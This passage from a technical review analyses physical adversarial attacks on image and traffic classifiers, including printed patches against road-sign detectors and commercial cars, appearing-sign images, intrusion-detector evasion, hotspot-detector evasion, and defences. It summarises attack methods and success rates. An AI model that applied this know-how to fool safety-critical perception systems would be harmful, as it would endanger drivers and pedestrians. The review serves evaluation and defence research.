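| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Part of the drop is due to patch size rather than printing and photography. The patches usually filled about 2 per cent of the picture in the photographs, compared with 5 to 25 per cent in the digital test. When they filled less than 10 per cent of the picture, patches for Faster R-CNN produced the chosen object in 7 per cent of digital images and 15 per cent of photographs.

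The figures for "any object" are also hard to interpret. Detectors often labelled the patches as kites, and Braunegg and colleagues suspect this is because kites have similar bright colours. Detectors also gave round patches labels such as "frisbee" and "doughnut". An ordinary colourful disc might have received the same labels, but this comparison did not include one as a control.

For its main tests, *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) uses real street photographs with digitally drawn patches instead of printed ones. The benchmark contains 14,651 road signs. For each sign, software estimates the perspective and lighting and draws the patch to match. To match the lighting, it replaces each patch pixel P with αP + β, where α is the contrast and β the brightness estimated from the sign. In deep shade, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a bright pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.5.

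They chose these corrections by photographing 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and comparing the drawn patches with the printed ones. The comparison tested the position and colour of the drawn patches, but not whether a detector makes the same mistakes on drawn and printed patches.

Hingun and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the detector found the sign beforehand. This matters because Faster R-CNN missed 20.2 per cent of the signs even without a patch. With a 10-by-10-inch patch it missed 50.5 per cent, but by this measure the attack's success rate was 39.2 per cent.

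They also tried a simpler test, common in earlier work, that pastes one artificial picture of each sign onto various backgrounds. With the same patch size, the success rate against Faster R-CNN was 73.1 per cent in this test and 39.2 per cent on the real signs. Against another detector, YOLOF, the rates were 88.6 and 38.9 per cent. The types of sign also ranked differently in the artificial test, so scaling down its results would not correct them. Lighting accounted for much of the difference. Without the lighting correction, the success rate on real signs rose by 14 points for Faster R-CNN and 23 for YOLOF.

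### Simulators

A driving simulator such as CARLA can show the same patch from any distance and in any weather, whereas a photograph records only one viewpoint. But according to *ALLUDE* (2026), researchers currently leave a coloured placeholder in the scene and paste the patch over it after rendering, so the patch isn't part of the simulated scene. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* instead renders the patches inside CARLA, so that the simulator's lighting and materials affect them.

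Realistic lighting can hinder an attacker. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), daylight in the CARLA simulator bleached the patches' colours, so the researchers removed the realistic lighting effects and varied brightness and contrast at random instead. This made the patches easier to optimise, but it removed one of the conditions under which a printed patch would have to work.

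### AdvScene: mapping where a patch works

Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene tries to combine real scenes with free choice of viewpoint. It works in four steps:

1. Photograph a real scene from many positions and reconstruct it in 3D as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting.
2. Choose one view, the anchor, and compute a patch for it with an ordinary attack.
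3. Attach the patch to the object in the reconstruction.
4. Render the scene from many positions and run the classifier on each picture.

Attaching the patch is difficult because only the anchor view shows what it should look like. A patch floating in front of a sign could look right in that view but wrong from other angles. AdvScene therefore recolours the blobs already on the object's surface without moving them. It adds new blobs for fine detail, keeps these new blobs close to a flat plane fitted to the surface, and penalises changes to the rest of the scene.

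The output is an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the patch works. If θ describes the camera's position, direction and lens settings, and S(θ) is 1 when the attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, the envelope is the set of all θ for which S(θ) = 1.

To test the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects (three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder). They photographed each from many positions, worked out where the camera had been, and rendered the reconstruction from the same place. For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto a picture of the clean scene. The table shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label.

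| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | AdvScene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 31.7% | 57.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 53.4% | 47.2% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
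| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 34.8% | 8.3% |
| All | All | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30 per cent agreement with the photographs for AdvScene and 93.54 per cent for the pasted patch. They calculate agreement as 100 minus the gap between the two overall success rates, so errors in opposite directions cancel out, and a method could score 100 per cent while being wrong about every picture. The average gap across the eight rows of distances and angles is 6.3 points for AdvScene and 19.0 for pasting. AdvScene is still clearly better, but its predictions are much less exact than a reader would expect from the 99.30 per cent figure.

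Results for the pasted and real patches differed most in close views from the side. Within a metre and beyond 45 degrees, the real patch almost never worked, but pasting predicted success in about 60 per cent of views. Yuan and Zhang attribute this to pasting preserving a pattern that a real surface would show only at a slant. The angle can't be the whole reason, because the real patch worked in 66.9 per cent of views at the same angles from 1 to 3 metres. With only seven objects, different objects may dominate the results at different distances and angles.

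Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by 15 to 17 points, and pasting gave a closer estimate. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they limit their main conclusions to near and medium distances.

They then applied the method to 59 scenes from CO3D, a collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides, and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs from Waymo. For each scene they varied nine aspects of the view, such as distance and camera tilt, and rendered 2,457 pictures. Targeted attacks worked best near the anchor view and declined quickly away from it. In the driving scenes the decline was lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side, so moving the camera one way makes the sign look more slanted. A targeted patch made for an object in one CO3D scene hardly worked on the same kind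 of object in another.

Yuan and Zhang used the CO3D scenes to test what each term in the attacker's objective contributes. They changed one term at a time and measured how often the classifier gave the target label:

| Term | Effect on the envelope |
|---|---|
| Expectation over transformation (EOT) | Almost no success away from the anchor without it; much wider with rotations up to 20° and scaling from 0.7 to 1.25; no consistent gain from stronger versions |
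| Non-printability score | Little change at any weight |
| Total variation | Small gains near the best distance |
| L2 penalty | Little change |

EOT with only blur or only camera degradation, and no changes of geometry, left the success rate close to zero in most views.

The patches used to test the non-printability score were never printed. AdvScene took their colours from the digital anchor image, and Yuan and Zhang list printing defects among the factors they left out, along with lighting changes, weather and motion blur. Their experiment shows that using printable colours weakens the attack only slightly, but without printed patches it could not have shown the benefit of those colours.

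### Choosing a test and reporting it

| Method | What is real | Can the tester move the camera? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patches (APRICOT) | Patch, scene and camera | Only by taking more photographs | Few, uneven samples |
| Patches drawn on photographs (REAP) | Scene and camera | No | Drawn patches may affect a model differently from printed ones |
| Simulator (CARLA) | Nothing | Yes | Artificial scenes and lighting |
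| Reconstructed scene (AdvScene) | Scene, apart from reconstruction errors | Yes | Unreliable beyond 3 metres; no printing in the large tests |

These methods work best together. A tester can use a reconstruction to find where a patch is likely to work, then print the patch and photograph it in those places and just outside them. Bagley and colleagues' test with a screen is useful for comparing patches, but it omits the printing step.

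Anyone who reports an attack under physical or design rules should give:

- the rules, the tool that checked them and the number of outputs that failed;
- the method for confirming the true label after the change, including any threshold, such as 2 nanometres;
- the number of attempts, and whether it includes inputs the model already got wrong;
- the printer, material and camera, or the steps that software replaced;
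- the success rate at each distance and angle, with the number of photographs behind it;
- the results for the unaltered object and for a harmless pattern of the same size, from the same positions;
- any check that nobody ran;
- whether the error affected only the model or the whole system. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) treats these as separate tests, because a car may still drive safely after its detector makes a mistake.

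## How much protection the rules give image classifiers in practice

An attacker who must obey design rules or print a sticker has fewer changes to choose from than one who can set every pixel freely. There is a sound argument that this makes classifiers in such settings safer than ordinary tests suggest, but it covers much less than it seems to.

### What the argument proves

Let B be the set of inputs within a given norm budget of the original image, and let C again be the permitted set. An unrestricted attacker chooses from all of B. A rule-bound attacker with the same budget chooses only from inputs that are in both sets, written B ∩ C. Each of these is also in B, so

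highest loss in B ∩ C ≤ highest loss in B

Restricting the changes an attacker can make cannot strengthen the best attack at the same norm budget, because a classifier that withstands every input within that budget also withstands any subset the rules permit.

However, attackers bound only by the rules often have no reason to keep the norm small. They can choose any change in C, and much of C lies outside B. In the four-pixel example, the only adversarial change the rules permit has a norm of 1.414. A budget of 1 excludes that change, but an attacker bound only by the rules can make it. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of patches along the edges of traffic signs, notes that physical attacks typically need much larger perturbations than digital ones to still work when photographed. A classifier that withstands every change of up to 8/255 per pixel may still fail when someone puts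 a bold sticker on the sign.

The argument also concerns the best possible attack, whereas experiments measure particular attacks. On loan applications, Simonetto and colleagues' rule-bound evolutionary search succeeded far more often than PGD did without any rules, so PGD was evidently missing most of the adversarial examples. A failed search proves that a classifier is safe only if the search tried every permitted input. Liu and colleagues' black-box attack tried every legal rectangle on its grid, so when it failed, no single rectangle added on that grid could make the network misclassify that layout. The result doesn't cover adding two rectangles, or placing one 10 nanometres off the grid.

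Rules that are too narrow make a classifier look safer than it is. Liu and colleagues' vendor could not remove assist features, but Yang and colleagues' attack hid more hotspots when it allowed removals and freer placement. A tester of road-sign classifiers who permitted only printable colours would miss the attacks in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), which use light that people cannot see but many cameras register. Those attacks targeted classifiers with about 99 per cent accuracy, and their aims included getting a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign.

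### Rules learned from network traffic

*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether rules make a classifier safer, using network traffic records instead of images. The attacker wants a detector to label malicious traffic as benign. The main dataset, NSL-KDD, describes each connection by 41 features, such as the protocol, the service and the number of files accessed.

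Sheatsley and colleagues learned the rules from the data because nobody had supplied them. They chose the transport protocol (TCP, UDP or ICMP) as the primary feature, whose value limits the others. The rules allowed a feature with a protocol if at least one training record contained both. Splitting categories such as the service into separate yes-or-no features gave 123 features in all. The rules allowed 112 of them with TCP, but only 27 with UDP and 29 with ICMP.

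The Adaptive JSMA attack can raise or lower a feature, whichever helps the attack, while the original JSMA needs the direction fixed in advance. After each change, Adaptive JSMA makes the input obey the rules again. For example, if it changes the service from TFTP, which runs over UDP, to FTP, which needs TCP, it switches the protocol to TCP, sets every feature that TCP does not allow to 0, and continues the search among TCP features only.

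With full access to the model, the attack made more than 95 per cent of the records it tried look benign. The detector was already poor, though. In one run, it labelled 2,532 of 6,416 malicious records as benign before any had been altered. The attack then succeeded on at least 99 per cent of each type of intrusion among the other 3,884, changing about four of the 123 features on average.

Sheatsley and colleagues then froze random sets of features and attacked 317 records that the detector had classified with high confidence. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled about 12 of the 41 features, and was slightly below 50 per cent with five. They conclude that even much stricter rules would hardly hinder an attacker. The result could also support the opposite view, since an attacker limited to five features fails slightly more than half the time. But five features may allow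 more freedom than the number suggests, because the network service counts as one feature and has many possible values.

These success rates are unverified. The learned rules check each feature against the protocol, but not whether, say, two traffic rates are consistent with each other. Nobody replayed the altered traffic to see whether the intrusion still worked, which Sheatsley and colleagues say would be hard.

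A year later, several of the same researchers reached the opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. They started with every possible rule of a certain form and deleted any that a record contradicted. This left 5,330 rules for a version of NSL-KDD with 11 features, and 1,995 for a dataset of phishing websites. Up to 82 per cent of PGD's outputs broke the rules. Forcing the outputs to comply restored up to 34 per cent of the model's accuracy.

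Part of that gain comes from the scoring, because the researchers counted an output as correctly classified if the repair could not make it legal. The repair failed on about 40 per cent of PGD's phishing examples, but it worked nearly every time on examples from the researchers' own attack, which changes one feature at a time as JSMA does. Many of the failures were therefore due to PGD, which changes many features at once, and a better attacker would have avoided them.

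The paper also explains that the strictest rules that fit the data accept only the training records, so every attack against them fails. The researchers therefore used the loosest rules of their chosen form, to represent the least restricted attacker. Even so, genuine test records in the network data broke the learned rules 401 times, so a few of the rules forbid things that really happen.

### From traffic records to images

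As in the 2020 result, a small permitted set can still contain many adversarial examples for images, but the 95 per cent figure does not carry over. Sheatsley and colleagues attribute the ease of their attacks partly to the small number of features and partly to skewed data. For example, high counts of accessed files were strongly associated with benign traffic, so raising that one number had a large effect. Sometimes the same change to three features fooled the detector on more than 80 per cent of records. They suggest that images are less fragile in this way because they have many more dimensions and their features are more evenly distributed between the labels.

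The experiments on two image datasets, handwritten digits and German road signs, imposed no rules, so they cannot show how rules affect an image attack. In these experiments, Adaptive JSMA's examples transferred much less well between models as the number of dimensions grew. This matters for someone who cannot inspect the target model and must rely on transfer, such as a designer hiding gates from a thief.

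Experiments on layouts are a better guide for images, and in both of those described here the rules weakened the attacks but left the classifiers far from safe. Liu and colleagues' white-box attack followed every rule imposed on it and still hid a real hotspot in most attempts. The repair reduced the effect of CAPTIVE's perturbations, but RecoG-Net still misread more than a quarter of the gates in the matched test.

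### Stickers against commercial cars

Most tests of printed attacks use models that researchers have trained or downloaded. An early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports what it describes as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on four recent car models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

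They tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign are meant to stop the car from detecting it. They chose three that had already transferred between models in physical tests: Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 and two later attacks, SIB and FTE. None of the three had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the researchers who created them. They designed stickers for each attack using each of two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They did three drives for each combination.

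Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both involving stop signs and the same car, and the other 28 always failed. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer in the original papers. FTE had the best transfer rate in its own paper, at 89.8 per cent, and had fooled an unnamed commercial car there, but it failed in all ten of its combinations in this test.

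Each combination was run only three times, so one that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, by the calculation used earlier for photographs of stop signs. The overall pattern is much more certain than any single result.

### Why the attacks lost their force

The physical rules do not explain these failures, because every sticker had already been printed and fitted on its sign, and the rebuilt attacks worked outdoors on the models they were designed for. The attackers did not know which models the cars used, and a car does more with a detection than a classifier does.

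Wang, Xie and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars discard a sign only after passing it. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that does not exist, has to work only once.

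To estimate the effect, divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and let fᵢ be the attack's success rate in stretch i. The chances of success over the whole approach are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

Suppose an attack has an independent 50 per cent chance of success in each of five stretches. A hiding attack must succeed in all five, so it works 3 per cent of the time, while an appearing attack needs only one and works 97 per cent of the time. An average over frames would give both attacks 50 per cent.

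The table shows the first formula's results for stop signs, with each attack tested on the model it was designed for. The last row averages the results over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and memorisation times of up to a second.

| Distance from the sign | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
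| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average of the distances | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

RP2 hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but mostly fails within 15, so a car that remembers signs will nearly always detect the sign eventually. The formula treats the stretches as independent, which they probably are not, because a sticker that works unusually well on one drive may do so at every distance. This dependence would somewhat raise the chance of hiding the sign throughout, but RP2 would still have to work in the stretch where it succeeds only 10 per cent of the time.

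For stickers transferred to six other public models, the same calculation lowers the average success rate from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent, fairly close to the 6.67 per cent on real cars. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the one car that showed no memory of signs resisted all six attacks on its stop signs, and the only car that any attack fooled has such memory. The first car's result may partly reflect the scoring, since an attack apparently counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any point before passing it.

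The low test speed probably helped all the cars detect the sign. For safety, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, at which a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres. A car in traffic at 30 miles per hour would have just over two seconds to detect the sign over the same distance.

### Signs that are not there

If memory favours appearing attacks, they should do better on commercial cars, and *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do. Its method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image model to produce a picture that resembles a logo or graffiti but that a detector identifies as a particular traffic sign. The attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time against the sign recognition of two leading car brands, tested with two types of sign in various positions.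 In wider physical tests, which varied distance, angle and lighting, it succeeded 83.3 per cent of the time on average.

This is strong evidence against relying on the low success rate of hiding attacks. It does not show that memory made the difference, because DiffSign also generates its patterns in a new way, and Ma and colleagues think these transfer better than patterns optimised pixel by pixel.

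DiffSign also needs a different permitted set, because the attacker can put the picture on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt without touching a real sign. A test that permits only stickers on existing signs would miss all of these attacks.

A picture is adversarial here only if people do not see a traffic sign in it, so the true label needs checking here too. In a user study, 68 per cent of participants recognised the pictures from an earlier text-to-image attack as the signs they imitated, so the detector was arguably right in those cases. DiffSign's prompts and loss function discourage telltale features such as the word "STOP".

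### The transferable patches of April 2026

Two papers from April 2026 try to make patches that work on detectors the attacker has never seen. Neither tests a commercial system.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, present TriPatch, a method that attacks several stages of a detector at once. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes around each person, gives each a confidence score, and then deletes near-duplicates. TriPatch lowers the scores, moves the boxes away from the person, and disrupts the deletion step. An attack on only one stage can fail because the other stages compensate.

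One study designed an adversarial patch for each of eight detectors and tried each patch on all eight. On a standard set of pedestrian photographs, average precision fell from 100 to below 45 in all 64 combinations. The study includes no plain or random patch for comparison, so some of the drop may come from covering part of the person.

In the physical tests, volunteers wore a printed patch 24 centimetres across, at three angles and distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, with 20 trials of each combination. Yan and colleagues report high success rates and describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance. But a car has to detect a pedestrian from tens of metres away, where the patch would cover far fewer pixels. They don't break down the physical results by detector, so the evidence for transfer comes from digital images.

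Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, design one patch on two detectors together, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and adjust the weight of each during the optimisation. They then test it on a third, SSD, and include plain patches as controls:

| Patch | SSD's average precision |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.2 |
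| Plain white | 52.1 |
| Older patch, designed on YOLOv5 | 37.5 |
| New patch, designed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 32.1 |
| New patch, designed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 21.0 |

The new patch lowered SSD's score by 20 points more than a plain white one, so much of its effect transferred. Designing it on SSD would have lowered the score by another 11 points. These results are also digital. Zhu and colleagues show photographs of their physical tests but give no success rates.

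Both papers add evidence that an attacker does not need access to the target model, at least among public detectors. Neither shows whether such patches would work on a commercial car, where Wang, Xie and colleagues found the largest losses.

### Hotspot detectors that read polygons

The evidence on chip layouts has a different gap, because the published attacks targeted old detectors. Liu and colleagues attacked fairly small convolutional networks that take frequency coefficients as input. Kang Liu, who led that work, has since helped design two detectors that are more accurate.

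One of them, by Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable CNN-Based Lithographic Hotspot Detection Through Error Marker Learning*, still takes an image as input. It first learns to mark where the simulation found a defect, then classifies the clip from its own marks. It catches 99.78 per cent of hotspots and raises false alarms on 5.29 per cent of sound clips. Sun and colleagues also examined which parts of a layout influence older detectors, and these were often corners and boundaries away from the defect. If a detector relies on shapes that have little to do with the defect, an attacker can change its output without repairing the hotspot, which might help explain why the attacks succeed.

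The other, from *Location is All You Need* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), uses a graph instead of an image. It cuts each polygon into rectangles, which become the nodes of the graph. Each node holds the coordinates of two opposite corners, and links join rectangles that touch or that face each other across a gap of less than 65 nanometres. A graph neural network passes information along the links and combines all the nodes into one prediction. On the harder of two datasets, it detected 98.5 per cent of hotspots, against 93.7 per cent for a network that uses frequency coefficients, and raised fewer false alarms.

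Neither group tested its detector against adversarial layouts, and there seems to be no published attack on a detector that reads polygons. High accuracy is weak evidence that a detector would resist one, since Liu and colleagues also hid most of the hotspots they tried to hide from their more accurate network. A detector that reads polygons doesn't use the frequency transform, but their black-box search could still work on it because the search needs only legal rectangles and the hotspot probability. Each added rectangle becomes a new node in the graph and contributes to the final prediction, even if it is too far away to be linked to any other node.

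The new detector's speed would also help an attacker. It takes about 73 microseconds per clip, so testing 1,600 legal rectangles would take roughly 0.12 seconds, not counting the time to build the graphs. Testing all 1.3 million pairs would take about a minute and a half, so a defender could also search exhaustively. If no single rectangle or pair fooled the detector, the search would prove the clip safe from up to two added rectangles on that grid.

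## Training classifiers against the changes the rules allow

A defender can run an attack before anyone else does and train the classifier on the results. Adversarial training looks for network parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [highest loss(θ, x′, y) for x′ in S]

Finding the highest loss over S is an attack, and the minimisation is ordinary training on the examples that attack finds. Most research sets S to the inputs within a norm budget of x. The defender of a hotspot detector or a sign classifier can instead use the permitted set C, so that the network learns from changes an attacker could make. In practice no attack finds the true maximum, so the network learns only from the examples the chosen attack produces.

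### Retraining a hotspot detector on its own failures

Liu and colleagues retrained their smaller detector, network A, in rounds:

1. Run the white-box attack on every training hotspot that the network detects.
2. Simulate the lithography of each layout that fools the network, and keep only those that are still hotspots.
3. Add these to the training data with the label "hotspot", and retrain.
4. Repeat with the new network.

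The first round added 1,725 layouts. The retrained network then detected 3,910 hotspots in the enlarged training set, and attacking those produced another 2,141 layouts for the second round. The black-box attack would have found more examples, but it was too slow for this purpose.

| | Original network | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 99.7% | 73.6% | 37.2% |
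| Hotspots caught without an attack | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy without an attack | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Average shapes added | 5.3 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| Seconds per clip | 8.6 | 18.2 | 22.9 |

Retraining cut the attack's success by nearly two thirds without reducing accuracy, but the detector is still poor. Out of 100 hotspots, the final network misses 28 without any attack and about 27 more under attack.

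The 37.2 per cent success rate is also unverified, because Liu and colleagues report no simulations of the test layouts that fooled the retrained networks. They did run simulations on the training hotspots, where verified success fell from 83 per cent for the original network to 55 per cent after one round of retraining.

All 3,866 added layouts are hotspots with extra assist features. Liu and colleagues left out the layouts that the attack had repaired, and they added no non-hotspot clips with extra features. The network may therefore have partly learned to treat unusual assist features as a sign of a hotspot. Its accuracy on ordinary clips would not reveal this. A simple check would be to add legal rectangles at random to non-hotspot clips, confirm by simulation that the clips still print well, and count how many the network flags as hotspots.

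### Penalising curvature

Pan and colleagues tried curvature regularisation, a defence that needs no adversarial examples and that others had developed for photographs. Adversarial training tends to flatten the loss around each training input, and curvature regularisation aims for the same effect by penalising the curvature directly.

The Hessian H, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss ℓ, describes the curvature at a layout x. For an image of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels it has about 18 trillion entries, so the method estimates its effect along a single direction z from two gradients:

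Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

Here h is the length of the step. Leaving out the constant factor, training minimises

ℓ(x) + η‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the loss rises by 0.1t + at² at a distance t along z, and that h is 1. The slope changes by 2a over the step, so the penalty is 4a². If a is 0.05, the loss has risen by 6 at a distance of 10. If training reduces a to 0.005, it has risen by only 1.5, and an attacker would have to go further to do the same damage.

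The plain version uses the direction

z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

which moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount. This suits an L-infinity budget but matches no legal edit to a layout. Pan and colleagues replace it with

z′ = (mᵢ − mᵣ) / ‖mᵢ − mᵣ‖

The mask mᵢ is 1 wherever an attacker could insert an assist feature. It excludes the forbidden zones around vias, the 40 nm around existing features, and anywhere too far from the vias. The mask mᵣ is 1 on existing assist features, which an attacker could remove. For a row of five pixels in which the second and third are free for insertion and the fifth belongs to an existing assist feature, mᵢ − mᵣ is (0, 1, 1, 0, −1) and z′ is (0, 0.58, 0.58, 0, −0.58).

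The step faintly fills all the available space and faintly erases every existing feature at once. With h = 1, as in the experiments, each pixel changes by about 0.001 if a quarter of the clip is editable. Inserting one solid rectangle of 40 by 90 pixels is a step of length 60. The penalty therefore flattens the loss along one direction close to the original layout, while the attacker makes much larger changes in a few chosen places. Whether the loss stays flat that far from the layout has to be tested experimentally.

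Pan and colleagues trained each version on 68,565 clips and attacked 400 test hotspots with the group gradient method, allowing up to 20 changes per clip.

| Training | Hotspots caught before attack | Hotspots caught after attack | Reported attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 74.3% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| Adversarial training | 69.0% | 59.5% | 44.0% |
| Plain curvature regularisation | 82.0% | 63.0% | 23.1% |
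| Rule-guided curvature regularisation | 85.0% | 69.0% | 18.8% |

The figures for adversarial training contradict each other. The detection rate fell from 69.0 to 59.5 per cent, which means that the attack hid about 14 per cent of the hotspots the detector had caught, but the reported success rate is 44 per cent. In the first test group, the reported success rate corresponds to 26 of 69 hotspots, which would leave 43 detected, but the paper gives 60. The other three rows are consistent. Pan and colleagues write that adversarial training failed, which fits the 44 per cent, but it isn't clear from the paper which figure is wrong. Whichever it is, both regularised detectors caught more hotspots after the attack than the adversarially trained one did.

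The defended detectors also caught more hotspots before the attack, which Pan and colleagues attribute to less overfitting. Under attack, the probability that the detector ranks a random clip with a hotspot above a random clip without one rose from 0.786 with no defence to 0.881 with the rule-guided defence, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more clips.

The evidence that the design rules themselves help is weaker. The attack hid 76 of the 328 hotspots detected by the plain version and 64 of the 340 detected by the rule-guided one, a gap small enough to be chance. In one of the four test groups, the plain version did slightly better. The two versions also used different step lengths and penalty strengths, so the masks may not be the reason for the gap.

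### Why the two studies disagree about adversarial training

If the 44 per cent is right, adversarial training worked well for Liu and colleagues and not at all for Pan and colleagues. Their procedures differed in almost every respect:

| | Liu and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Inserts rectangles on a grid | Inserts rectangles of random size and removes existing ones |
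| Altered layouts added | 1,725, then 2,141 more | 750 |
| Their share of all training hotspots | 38%, then 58% | 13% |
| Rounds | Two | One |
| Check on labels | Lithography simulation | None reported |
| Retraining | Apparently continues from the existing network | Starts from scratch |

The number of examples and rounds probably matters a lot. Pan and colleagues stopped after one round. Liu and colleagues used more than twice as many examples in their first round, after which their attack still succeeded 73.6 per cent of the time. The success rate fell more in the second round.

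Training the new network from scratch may have wasted many of the examples, which were crafted to fool the old one. A network with different random starting values may have different weaknesses, and a second round of attacks, against the new network, would have found them.

Some of the 750 labels may also have been wrong. If accidental repairs were as common as in Liu and colleagues' tests, at 13 to 23 per cent, about 100 to 170 of Pan and colleagues' examples would have been sound clips labelled as defective. This might help explain why the detector caught fewer hotspots even without an attack. Pan and colleagues instead argue that training on altered layouts makes the network learn trivial features and neglect important ones. They also argue that a few examples cover only a small part of what the attacker can do, and their attack did have more options than Liu and colleagues'.

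An experiment could separate these causes by keeping the network and the attack the same and varying only the number of rounds, the starting weights or the labels, but neither study did this.

### What an adaptive attack would have to try

An adaptive attack is one designed against the defended classifier, with knowledge of the defence. Both studies computed new perturbations on the defended networks, which is the minimum. But neither changed the attack to suit the defence. Liu and colleagues even tested with the same method, grid and shortlist that had produced the training examples, so their network may have learned to resist only that search. A stronger test would include:

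- the black-box search over every legal rectangle, which had already beaten the white-box attack on network B;
- changes missing from the training data, such as removals, vertical rectangles and positions off the 40 nm grid;
- searches that add two shapes at once, or that undo earlier choices;
- lithography simulation of every layout that fools the defended network.

The black-box search matters most for curvature regularisation. The penalty acts on the network's gradients, and the group gradient method uses them to rank its changes. If training only made the gradients less informative, the attack would fail even though successful changes still existed, and the black-box search could still find them. Until someone runs that search, the 18.8 per cent is best read as the success rate of one gradient-based attack.

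### Training against rectangles on faces and signs

A defender against printed attacks faces a wider range of shapes, from eyeglass frames to stickers on a sign. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, reduce them to a single model: the attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and fills it with any pattern. Their training method computes the attack in two stages:

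1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Fix the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it.

A faster version shortlists positions by the sum of the squared gradients inside the rectangle, keeping 30 positions for a face and 10 for a sign. Wu and colleagues use only the size of the gradient because a sticker can make a pixel brighter or darker. Liu and colleagues' shortlist adds up the gradients with their signs, because a new assist feature can only turn pixels on.

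They compared this with two defences built for norm budgets. One was adversarial training with PGD, in which the L-infinity budget grew in stages. The other was randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common prediction. The table shows the percentage of images each network classified correctly. The stop signs carried stickers like those of Eykholt and colleagues, and the faces carried a square patch covering 10 or 25 per cent of the image.

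| Defence | Ordinary signs | Stop signs with stickers | Faces, 10% patch | Faces, 25% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 25 | 41.2 | 5.8 |
| Norm-based adversarial training | 97.0 | 42.5 | 34.4 | 19.0 |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2 | 62.5 | 36.3 | 16.0 |
| Training against rectangles | 92.5 | 90.5 | 97.3 | 44.1 |

Other settings of the two norm-based defences reached 54 and 59 per cent with the 10 per cent patch, still far below 97 per cent. With a patch covering 5 per cent of the face, norm-based training reduced the share of faces the network identified to 48 per cent, from 81 per cent without any defence.

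Norm-based training did protect the face network against the kind of attack it was designed for. Under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255, the trained network had an accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with zero for the undefended one. It had learned to resist faint changes across the whole image, which is a different problem from resisting a bold patch in one place.

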